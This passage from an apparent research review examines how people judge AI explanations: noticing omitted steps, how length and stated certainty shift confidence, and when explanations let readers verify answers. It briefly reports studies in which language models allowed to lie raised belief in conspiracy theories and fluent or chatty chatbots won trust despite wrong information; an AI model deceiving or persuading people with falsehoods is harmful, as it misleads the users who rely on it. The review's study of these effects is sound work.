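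The calculation assumes that every chain arouses some degree of suspicion, and that readers report an error when their suspicion passes a threshold. It also assumes that suspicion follows one bell curve for clean chains and another, equally wide, for flawed ones. *d′* is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, so a score of 0 means that readers report errors in flawed chains no more often than in clean ones. *d′* can be converted to the AUC, which is the share of pairs in which a flawed chain arouses more suspicion than a clean one. Under these assumptions, that share would be about 70% for omissions, 86% for contradictions and 85% for hallucinations.

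Because each participant judged only one chain, these scores describe the group, not individual readers. They are also estimates, with 95% intervals of roughly 0.5 to 1.0 for omissions and 1.2 to 1.8 for contradictions if each condition had about 200 people.

False alarms make a bigger difference when the results are split by verdict.

| Chain | Error reported, verdict matches the label | Error reported, verdict contradicts the label |
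|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict contradicted the label, readers reported more errors in chains with omissions, but they also reported far more in clean chains. They were therefore worse at telling the two apart, with a *d′* for omissions of only 0.6, compared with about 1.3 when the verdict matched the label. Many of the extra reports probably came from people who disliked the verdict and assumed the reasoning must be wrong, rather than from closer scrutiny. The 1.3 is uncertain because it depends on the 4% of about 100 readers, only four people, who reported an error in a clean chain when the verdict matched the label. If eight had done so, *d′* would still be 0.9.

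This study is only weak evidence that readers are worst at noticing omissions when the verdict is wrong. Moral questions have no settled answers, and the study counts a verdict as "correct" if it matches the annotators' consensus. A participant who rejected a verdict and reported an error in a clean chain may have had a sound objection to the reasoning. For the same reason, agreeing with an "incorrect" verdict isn't clearly over-reliance. The comparison needs repeating with questions that have known answers.

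### Agreement, trust and confident wording

A missing step lowered average ratings of agreement and trust only slightly. The drop was larger when the verdict matched the label, with agreement falling from 5.86 to 5.15 and trust from 4.45 to 3.72. Both ratings were already low when the verdict contradicted the label, and the missing step didn't reduce them further.

Readers who missed an error of any kind rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12 on average, close to the ratings for chains without errors. Those who reported the error averaged 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust. Park and colleagues do not conclude that agreement makes people less attentive. Readers chose whether to report an error, and those who already disagreed with a verdict may have looked harder for errors.

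The researchers also counted readers who missed an error and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. This happened with 27.5% of omissions, 14.5% of contradictions and 13.0% of hallucinations. An appendix gives higher figures for omissions, 42% with correct verdicts and 35% with incorrect ones, so the exact share is uncertain. In the main figures, the share is highest for omissions because readers missed them more often. Among readers who missed the error, about 45% gave a high rating when it was an omission, 47% when it was a contradiction and 39% when it was a hallucination, so an unnoticed omission was no more persuasive than an unnoticed contradiction.

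Each chain was also written in one of three tones: hedged, with words such as "might" and "seems"; neutral, with "likely" and "suggests"; or confident, with "definitely" and "obvious". Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes readers check less carefully, especially for omissions.

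Confident wording may have made readers less willing to report any error rather than less able to recognize one. The rates for tone average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of chain and well below the 58% average for the three flawed kinds, so they appear to include clean chains. If they do, part of the drop could be a reduction in false alarms.

### Models asked to find the same errors

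Developers increasingly use one model to check another's reasoning, so Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models that could process images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Individual models detected 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of hallucinations.

The instructions greatly affected how many omissions a model found. The table shows the results of changing the prompt for a model acting as judge, with *d′* again calculated from the researchers' rates.

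| Instruction | Omissions detected | False alarms on clean chains | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question that people answered | 31% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Definitions of the three error types | 79% | 20% | 1.6 |
| An added instruction to look for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |

Defining an omission made the judge much better at finding one. Telling it to look for a missing premise raised detection further, but mostly by making it more likely to flag any chain, complete or not. The researchers had already used a judge with these definitions to screen the edited chains, which may have inflated the result for the prompt with the definitions. They didn't test whether the definitions would help people.

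Similar results come from other kinds of text. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from worked solutions to maths problems and asked four models whether the answer followed. The models accepted 78–99% of the altered solutions. The largest model flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in models that check AI-written medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They attribute it to asking whether anything is missing, which gives a model nothing specific to check. When models instead listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note, they flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of complete notes. The best of the simpler scoring methods flagged 8.3%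 and 6.5%.

Background knowledge can make missing steps harder to notice. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports cases in which models filled a gap in a definition instead of detecting it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning included the fact that a computer loads pages "into main memory only when they are referenced". The researchers had removed this part from the definition, but the model still accepted the incomplete version. A knowledgeable person could make the same mistake.

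Expert readers, however, may not share the models' particular weakness with omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot because they have to notice that something is absent. But Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Physicians may know what such a message should contain, which would help them notice what is missing.

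### How common omissions are

Omissions that readers rarely notice matter more if models often make them. Park and colleagues collected the six models' unedited explanations of their verdicts on 200 scenarios, and GPT-5.2 labelled the errors. Omissions were the most common type, reported in 56–68% of chains. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where a judge using the same definitions found an error of any type in only 23% of GPT-5.2's chains on 50 scenarios. The higher figures may be shares of all errors rather than of all chains.

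*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) reports much lower omission rates in reasoning about medical records. A model judge found omissions in 1.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning traces, 1.7% of Qwen2.5-72B's and 3.0% of Llama-3.3-70B's. Hallucinations were more common, at 7.7–25.4%. But in three audits of AI-written clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54–86.3% of all errors. Notes and reasoning traces can leave out different things, because a note has to record whatever matters from a consultation, while a trace only has to support one answer. Estimates from a model judge are also uncertain because its ability to find omissions depends heavily on the prompt.

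### A short rationale may have no omission

A short rationale can be complete, since a rationale is incomplete only if it leaves out a step that the verdict needs. These results therefore don't show that short rationales are dangerous in themselves. "The carts stick together, so they move at the same velocity" is enough for a reader who knows that only one of the four options is correct. A page on the physics of collisions would still be incomplete if it never mentioned the masses, because the claim that the momenta differ depends on them. Extra text helps when it supplies something the reader lacks, as the more complete explanations of the music recommender did.

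Park and colleagues removed one sentence from a chain of several steps, so their 39.4% describes how often people notice a gap in an otherwise full explanation. Readers might treat a one-line rationale differently. Korman and Khemlani's participants rated a single causal statement as fairly incomplete even though it had no gap in the middle, which suggests that people can recognize when an explanation is thin. They may be less likely to notice that something is missing from a longer chain with smooth transitions. Neither study directly compared short and long explanations.

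Writers, like speakers, can leave out what their audience can fill in. Madiraju notes that accepting a solution is defensible when the deleted step can be inferred from the rest, and Fox and colleagues make a similar allowance for concise medical notes.

When a rationale must omit a needed step, marking the gap may help. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were much better at identifying missing text when placeholders marked its position. The experiment tested models rather than people, but a reader who sees that a step is missing at least knows where to look. Cutting repetition from the cart explanation would not create such a gap, but cutting the three words "the masses differ" would leave the claim about momentum unsupported.

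## How length raises confidence in a verdict

Readers who can't tell whether an explanation is correct or complete can still see how long it is. Length is a reasonable clue to what a person knows, because most people struggle to write a page about something they don't understand. A student who fills a page about colliding carts, for example, has probably studied mechanics. A language model can write a page in support of any answer, so the length of its explanation is much weaker evidence of knowledge.

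People may respond to length even when the extra text adds no information. Steyvers and colleagues cite work by Goldberg and colleagues on peer reviews of research papers. People found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the reviews contained the same information as shorter ones.

Longer text can also persuade because it contains more arguments, which may be false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, attribute language models' persuasiveness to their ability to deliver a lot of relevant evidence. In their four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief, and debunking had no consistent advantage over promoting the conspiracy.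 Participants rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than those that debunked it. These experiments compared opposing arguments rather than long and short ones, so they can't show how much of the effect came from the amount of text.

### Nine explanations of each answer

Steyvers and colleagues varied length directly in the study that includes the cart question. They recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person saw 40 questions with an AI model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Of these people, 122 read the models' default explanations and 179 read explanations in nine styles.

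GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, at levels from high school to professional exams. The third model, which the paper calls GPT-4o but was actually the smaller GPT-4o mini, answered trivia questions. The researchers expected most participants to lack the knowledge to answer the multiple-choice questions alone, so their estimates would depend mainly on the explanation. A clue such as length should matter most in that situation.

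The nine styles combined three lengths with the three levels of certainty from the cart example: sure, somewhat sure and not sure. Each explanation began by stating its level of certainty. Only the prompt for the short version mentioned length. The third version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, with no reasons. The table shows the median number of words.

| Model and questions | Long | Short | Certainty only |
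|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 95 | 24 | 9 |

No participant saw the same question twice, but each question appeared about equally often in every style across all participants. The length of an explanation therefore gave no indication of whether the answer was correct.

### More confidence, but no better discrimination

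Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no reasons. The researchers report a Bayes factor of 25 for the difference between long and short explanations, and above 100 for the difference between short explanations and no reasons. A Bayes factor of 25 means the data are 25 times as probable if there is a difference as if there is none. It measures the strength of the evidence, so a small difference can have a large Bayes factor.

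The extra text, up to a hundred words, didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements of certainty. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as probable if the two were equal than if they differed. This is moderate evidence that long explanations made no difference to discrimination, so the lower score shouldn't be read as showing that they made it worse. A bare statement contains no reasons, so participants must have reached 0.57 using the question, the answer and what they already knew.

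A rise in confidence can change what people do even if it doesn't affect how well they tell correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a reader is 66% confident in a correct answer and 62% confident in a wrong one, and checks any answer they are less than 70% confident in. If longer explanations add ten points to both, the reader still has more confidence in the correct answer but no longer checks either. Ten extra points would improve calibration for someone who underestimated the model, but participants in this study mostly overestimated it.

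The experiment was a harsh test of long explanations because the researchers assigned the level of certainty regardless of whether the answer was right. The model had to justify the assigned level, which sometimes meant inventing doubts. In the cart example, the long "not sure" version begins by suggesting that the carts may move in different directions, although they are stuck together. Better explanations might have been more useful, but the 122 people who read default explanations, which the model wrote without an assigned level of certainty, did only slightly better, with average AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. This comparison is rough because it involves different people.

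Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants processed the explanations shallowly and used simple features such as length to judge the answers. That is plausible, but the long explanations also gave more reasons, and some participants may have found those convincing. In either case, the added material made people more confident without helping them find the errors.

People who know a subject should have less need to use length as a clue, since they can check the content, but the study tests this idea only weakly. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged GPT-3.5's default explanations about as well as the others did (AUC 0.600 against 0.579), with almost identical calibration. But participants rated their own knowledge, and most expected to get fewer than half of such questions right, so the comparison is little evidence about real experts. The researchers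 also didn't report whether length had less effect on the more knowledgeable group.

### How far people overestimated the models

With default explanations, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero for perfect calibration, was 0.264 for GPT-3.5, 0.291 for PaLM 2 and 0.165 for GPT-4o mini. For the multiple-choice questions, most of this error came from overconfidence, with participants often giving high estimates for wrong answers.

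The choice of questions may explain part of the overconfidence, but it can't explain all of it. The researchers wanted roughly equal numbers of questions at each level of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than a random sample would. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would seem overconfident. But PaLM 2 was almost as accurate on the selected questions as on the full set (50% against 51%), and people's calibration was worst for that model. The selection doesn't affect the result for length, because the same questions appeared at every length.

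Default explanations may also sound more certain than they should. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, it tends to continue with text that makes the answer look right. They compare this to the way people remember the option they chose as better than it was. Training on the preferences of human raters may add to the problem, because raters tend to favour longer answers.

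### Matching stated certainty to the model's confidence

Stated certainty strongly affected participants' confidence in an answer. Confidence was lowest when the answer began "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure", with Bayes factors above 100 for each step and each model. Park and colleagues, by contrast, found that a hedged or confident tone hardly changed people's trust in moral reasoning. The results may differ because people overlook words such as "might" and "definitely" more easily than an opening sentence about whether the answer is right.

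If people respond to stated certainty, then stating it should help them when it reflects how likely the answer is to be correct. The researchers estimated this likelihood from the models' own probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option relative to the other three. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and measured the probability it assigned to "true". These probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers much better than participants did, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78.

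The researchers used a simple rule to choose the wording from this probability, *p*:

$$
\text{wording}=\begin{cases}
\text{“not sure”} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\
\text{“somewhat sure”} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\
\text{“sure”} & \text{if } p>\theta_2
\end{cases}
$$

For GPT-3.5, the thresholds θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a probability of 0.46 would begin "I am not sure" and one with a probability of 0.80, "I am sure".

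The researchers simulated this rule by filtering the responses they already had, so nobody in the study used a system that followed it. For each question, they worked out which wording the rule would choose and kept only the estimates from people who had seen that wording. Each question had appeared about equally often at all three levels of certainty, so this left roughly a third of the estimates. The table compares these with the estimates from people who read default explanations.

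| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE (lower is better) | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | AUC (higher is better) | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matching improved both measures for all three models. These results somewhat overstate the benefit because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data they used to measure it. When they averaged over every pair of thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649. Both are still better than with default explanations, but the gains are a little over half as large.

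Length could also have contributed, since the matched responses included short explanations and bare statements. Shorter text lowers confidence, which would improve the calibration of overconfident people even if the stated certainty had no effect. Another experiment, with 81 people, makes length unlikely to be the main reason. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and the researchers did not vary the length. After the same filtering, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.158 and an AUC of 0.678, and PaLM 2 had an ECE of 0.195 and an AUC of 0.689.

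Matching the stated certainty to the model's confidence improved participants' confidence estimates but not their answers, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the correct one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same option. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not their decisions, since people couldn't tell which answers were wrong among those with similar scores. A warning that an answer is doubtful would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer or ask an expert.

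UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* quotes Steyvers as saying that wording of this kind can improve users' calibration. The simulation supports that for people's first reactions, but it doesn't show what would happen after weeks of use, when people would have seen how often "I am sure" preceded a wrong answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which indicators of confidence and sources influenced first impressions of AI responses, but the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the response was correct. Interviews and a survey of 1,000 people also found that people interpreted an AI system's confidence in many different ways, so the same phrase may not affect everyone the same way.

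The rule also needs a good measure of confidence. Asking a chatbot how sure it is would be simpler than measuring probabilities, but Steyvers and colleagues note that such methods have been less accurate. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives a possible reason in its title. A model committed to a wrong answer may report high confidence in it, and a rule that relied on that report would make the error more convincing.

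### Evidence from more recent studies

GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini date from 2022 to 2024, and current models are far more capable. The effect of length on confidence may have changed, though the direction is unclear. High confidence is more often justified when a model makes fewer mistakes. But if the remaining mistakes are in questions that few readers can answer, readers may depend even more on superficial clues. The weak discrimination that Steyvers and colleagues found also came from explanations with visible flaws, such as the claim that collisions conserve velocity. Better-written explanations of wrong answers could be harder to detect.

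Several studies from 2026 bear on the question without repeating the experiment. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), about 400 people talked with an AI assistant that varied in warmth and in how far it adapted its answers to the user. The average length of its answers did not predict how much it persuaded them. Because length changed along with these features, the overall analysis can't isolate the effect of length. There was also no significant correlation between length and persuasion within any single version, where the correlations were at most 0.18 in size. But with around 100 people for each version, the study could easily have missed a small effect. The difference in answer length between people may also have been much smaller than the difference between 9 and 115 words.

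In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) asked American adults to evaluate climate claims with ChatGPT. Participants found semantically richer responses somewhat more credible. Semantic richness is related to the amount of content but is not the same as length. Differences between people, including how far they accepted the scientific consensus and how familiar they were with ChatGPT, mattered more. The result is a correlation from ordinary conversations, so richer responses may also have differed in other ways.

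Models that evaluate AI outputs may also become more confident when they have more to read. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o acted as judges, and both reported much higher confidence when given the fullest combination of information than when given the baseline. For DeepSeek-R1, the odds of a higher confidence rating were about 41 times as great. The content changed along with the amount, so length alone may not explain the increase, and a model's rating is poor evidence of how a person would react.

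### Where acceptance levels off

Even if longer explanations are more convincing, the effect may level off. *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025) tested Japanese explanations of several lengths in a task where participants chose a route and could accept or reject an AI system's recommendation. In the first experiment, explanations increased trust and acceptance compared with no explanation, but explanations of 100 and 300 characters had similar effects.

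A second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted more recommendations with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ significantly among the three longest versions. Trust ratings did not change with length. Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that beyond about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words, adding text has no effect on acceptance.

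The exact threshold is uncertain. The reported differences are between 50 characters and at least 300, so acceptance could level off anywhere in between. A statistically nonsignificant difference may also be real but too small for the experiment to detect. The firmer finding is that even a tenfold increase, from 100 to 1,000 characters, had no clear effect.

Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations increased confidence more than short ones did, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies cover different ranges of length. By the same conversion, 50 characters is about 25 English words, 300 is about 150 and 1,000 is about 500. Steyvers and colleagues' short explanations had median lengths of 24 to 34 words and their long ones 64 to 115, so their comparison lies mostly across the proposed threshold. Both studies found an effect of length in this range. Steyvers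 and colleagues didn't test explanations of several hundred words, so their results don't show whether confidence would have stopped rising.

The studies also measured different things. Confidence can rise from 70% to 80% without changing a decision, so acceptance may level off while confidence keeps rising. The unchanged trust ratings are consistent with both results if participants were rating the system in general, since a person can find one recommendation more convincing without changing their opinion of the system.

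The choice of route is also a matter of preference, with no correct answer, so higher acceptance in that experiment was neither over-reliance nor appropriate reliance. An explanation that mentions the view might reasonably persuade someone to choose a scenic route, but a longer explanation of a physics answer should persuade people only when the answer is right.

Fifty words is therefore a poor general target. An earlier experiment with visual tasks suggests the useful amount of explanation depends on the task's difficulty. Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI*, found that the AI system's result alone increased trust and performance in a simple task. In a more complex task, people benefited from heatmaps showing which parts of an image the system had focused on, if the maps were easy to interpret.

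### Length and polish

Longer text is often also smoother, with full sentences, transitions and a friendly tone, so people may be responding to the style rather than the length. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarizes research by the university's communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

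Users may still have taken errors into account. Suppose they added one point to a rating for fluent language and took one away for an incorrect answer. The fluent, incorrect chatbot and the curt, correct one would then receive equal ratings, although accuracy mattered as much as fluency. Testing whether users noticed the errors requires comparing the fluent chatbot's incorrect answers with equally fluent correct ones. Curt answers are also usually short, so some of the advantage of fluency may come from length.

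A conversational style can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. The researchers suggest that this style makes people less likely to think that machines lack intuition and judgement. A chatbot can sound conversational in one sentence, so this effect doesn't require a long answer.

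Polished writing is unlikely to explain all of the difference that Steyvers and colleagues found, because the same models produced the long and short explanations, and both versions used complete, grammatical sentences. But the longer explanations had more room for transitions and a concluding sentence, which may have made them sound more authoritative. A cleaner experiment would vary length and prose quality separately, keep the reasons the same, and include both correct and incorrect answers.

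## When an explanation helps a reader catch a wrong verdict

To catch a wrong verdict, a reader needs a way to check it, and checking takes effort. An explanation that makes readers more confident in every verdict doesn't help them catch the wrong ones. Two related theories propose that explanations help when they make checking easy enough to be worth doing.

### Checking an answer instead of working it out

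Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI system's answer. Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI system's answer is that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Someone with only this answer must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the system also draws the path, they can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze.

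Fok and Weld compare the drawn path to a certificate in computer science, a piece of evidence that makes an answer quick to confirm. For example, it can take a very long time to find out whether a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

A path that crosses no walls proves that the maze has a solution, but the maze may still have one if the path crosses a wall. Similarly, a reader who finds a mistake in a rationale knows that the argument fails, but the verdict may still be right, as it was in the cart example.

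The same kind of explanation can let a reader check an AI's verdict on one task but not on another. If the highlighted words "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" come from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can rely on them to confirm where he was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to tell whether a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

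Fok and Weld also classified 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In the five cases where they judged that it did, people working with the AI system outperformed both the system alone and people alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, showing the AI's answer with a confidence score and no explanation worked too. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld made these judgements after the results were known, so the theory could have influenced how they classified borderline cases.

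Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the value of being right, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth the effort. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the experiments, a simulated AI was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

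A highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. In a small maze, finding the exit takes little more effort than following the line. When the system gave the path in words instead ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers more often than with the highlighted path, and about as often as with no explanation. The words contained the same information, but the reader had to trace them through the maze one step at a time.

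Two other versions of the explanation made errors easier to see. One stopped the line at the wall it should not have crossed, and the other continued it past the wall in blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong answer. The 16 who saw the line stop accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and the shorter line was not clearly better or worse than the full one. These groups were small, and the comparison was exploratory. In a separate experiment, paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance, as the theory predicts.

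### Why too little and too much text could both fail

Neither theory is mainly about length, but together they have consequences for it. A simple formula, offered here as an illustration, shows the trade-off. A reader checks a verdict when

$$p\,v > rL + W(L)$$

Here *p* is how likely the reader thinks the verdict is to be wrong, and *v* is how much they would gain by catching the error. *L* is the number of words in the explanation, *r* is the effort of reading each word, and *W*(*L*) is the work that remains after reading.

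When an explanation is very short, checking the verdict takes almost as much work as solving the problem without help. Each useful step in the explanation reduces that work. Once the reader has every step they need, more text only adds reading time. The total effort of reading and checking therefore falls and then rises as the explanation gets longer.

Suppose a reader needs 60 seconds to solve a problem and reads four words a second. A 20-word explanation that supplies the key step takes 5 seconds to read and leaves 15 seconds of work, for a total of 20. Adding 200 words that repeat the point brings the total to 70 seconds, longer than solving the problem without help.

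The best length depends on the explanation, the problem and the reader, so no word count is ideal in general. A highlighted phrase from a film review may leave the reader with as much work to check the verdict as before, and more such phrases would only add reading time. Some explanations help even when they are incomplete. Fok and Weld expect that a line covering 90% of the path through a maze would still be useful, because the reader would only have to find the rest.

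Other questions need a fuller explanation. If the question is which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to one exit wouldn't help much, because the reader would still have to find the paths to the other two. They predict that showing all three paths would help, but they didn't test either prediction. For a multiple-choice question, the same reasoning suggests that a sentence about each rejected option may help more than another argument for the chosen one.

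Longer explanations also raise readers' confidence, which can lower *p*. A reader who thinks an error is unlikely has less reason to look for one. The formula covers only whether a reader tries to check, and someone who tries may still fail, especially if the explanation omits a step.

### Short, medium and long explanations of reasoning problems

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, looked for a middle length that worked best. They asked 24 people, mostly professionals in fields such as finance and healthcare, to judge responses from ChatGPT, running GPT-5. The 15 questions came from a modified version of the Watson–Glaser critical thinking test, which employers use to assess job applicants. One question was whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies assumes that free speech "hasn't always been an important part of a democracy". ChatGPT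 answered no because the statement doesn't mention history.

Each response had a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis unchanged. Participants judged whether each response was correct. The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, averaging 82, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length. The table gives the estimated share of correct judgements, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

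| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Response is correct | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Friedman and colleagues describe medium length as a potential "sweet spot". The result fits the account based on the effort of checking, but it is weak evidence for an ideal length.

Only seven responses were wrong, an average of just over two at each length. Each question had only one response, so the wrong medium-length responses answered different questions from the wrong short and long ones. A single medium-length response with an obviously wrong conclusion could have produced much of the medium-length advantage. Friedman and colleagues tried to allow for differences between questions by giving each question its own baseline in their statistical model. But because each question appeared at only one length,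 they couldn't separate the effect of its difficulty from the effect of length.

The intervals are wide, and they may still be too narrow because the model did not account for differences between participants, each of whom judged all 15 responses. By a rough calculation from the intervals, the medium result is 2.3 standard errors above the short one and 1.8 above the long one. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2, so the advantage of medium responses over long ones is less certain than their advantage over short ones.

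The planted errors were also unusual in that the analysis was intact, so a reader could catch the error by noticing that the conclusion contradicted the analysis. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". An explanation that argues consistently for a wrong answer has no such contradiction, so readers might need a different amount of text to find the flaw.

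The 54% for medium-length responses is only about as good as guessing, which would be right half the time, while most readers accepted the errors in short and long responses. A better test would give different readers short, medium and long explanations of the same wrong answer. Friedman and colleagues suggest versions of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

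In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment comparing bare answers with explained ones. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered four of each person's questions correctly and four incorrectly. Some of its answers were a single sentence, while others came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer.

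| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta is right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta is wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made participants 11.0 percentage points more likely to accept correct answers and 4.6 points more likely to accept wrong ones. With 308 answers in each condition, the second increase could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that explanations didn't help people catch errors. Sources did help, raising participants' accuracy by 10.0 points when the answer was wrong.

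Participants' accuracy was very low when Theta was wrong because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what participants already believed. Even without an explanation, people accepted Theta's wrong answers more often (78.2%) than its correct ones (67.2%).

The best format depends on how accurate the AI system is. Theta was right half the time, and participants answered 44.5% of questions correctly when shown only its answer, 47.7% with explanations, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, the figures would have been 62.7%, 72.1%, 69.2% and 74.2%, in the same order. Sources without an explanation would still be best for catching errors, but providing both would give the highest overall accuracy.

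Fok and Weld call reliance appropriate when a person could expect the AI system to outperform them, so they don't treat every accepted error as a failure of judgement. Someone who is right 60% of the time and defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time has chosen sensibly, even when the system turns out to be wrong. Kim and colleagues' participants did not know that Theta was wrong half the time, so accepting its answers may have been reasonable. The results still show that the explanations failed to alert them to the errors.

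Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants opened a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, their accuracy was 37.0% if they opened a source and 24.2% if they didn't. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, unlike some that chatbots provide.

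Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained evidence against their own conclusion. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader can divide the two figures and see that Brazil's share is only about half. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time with self-contradictory explanations and 16.7% with consistent ones.

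About seven in ten people accepted an answer that its explanation contradicted. Accuracy on these questions was not much higher than the 26.8% average for wrong answers with no explanation, so the contradictions mainly offset the disadvantage of seeing an explanation. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, and the three questions that had them may have differed from the others in difficulty.

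### Quick judgements that miss errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a case where the explanation that was fastest to use was the worst for catching errors. They asked 162 people to judge details that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the detail, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

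| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
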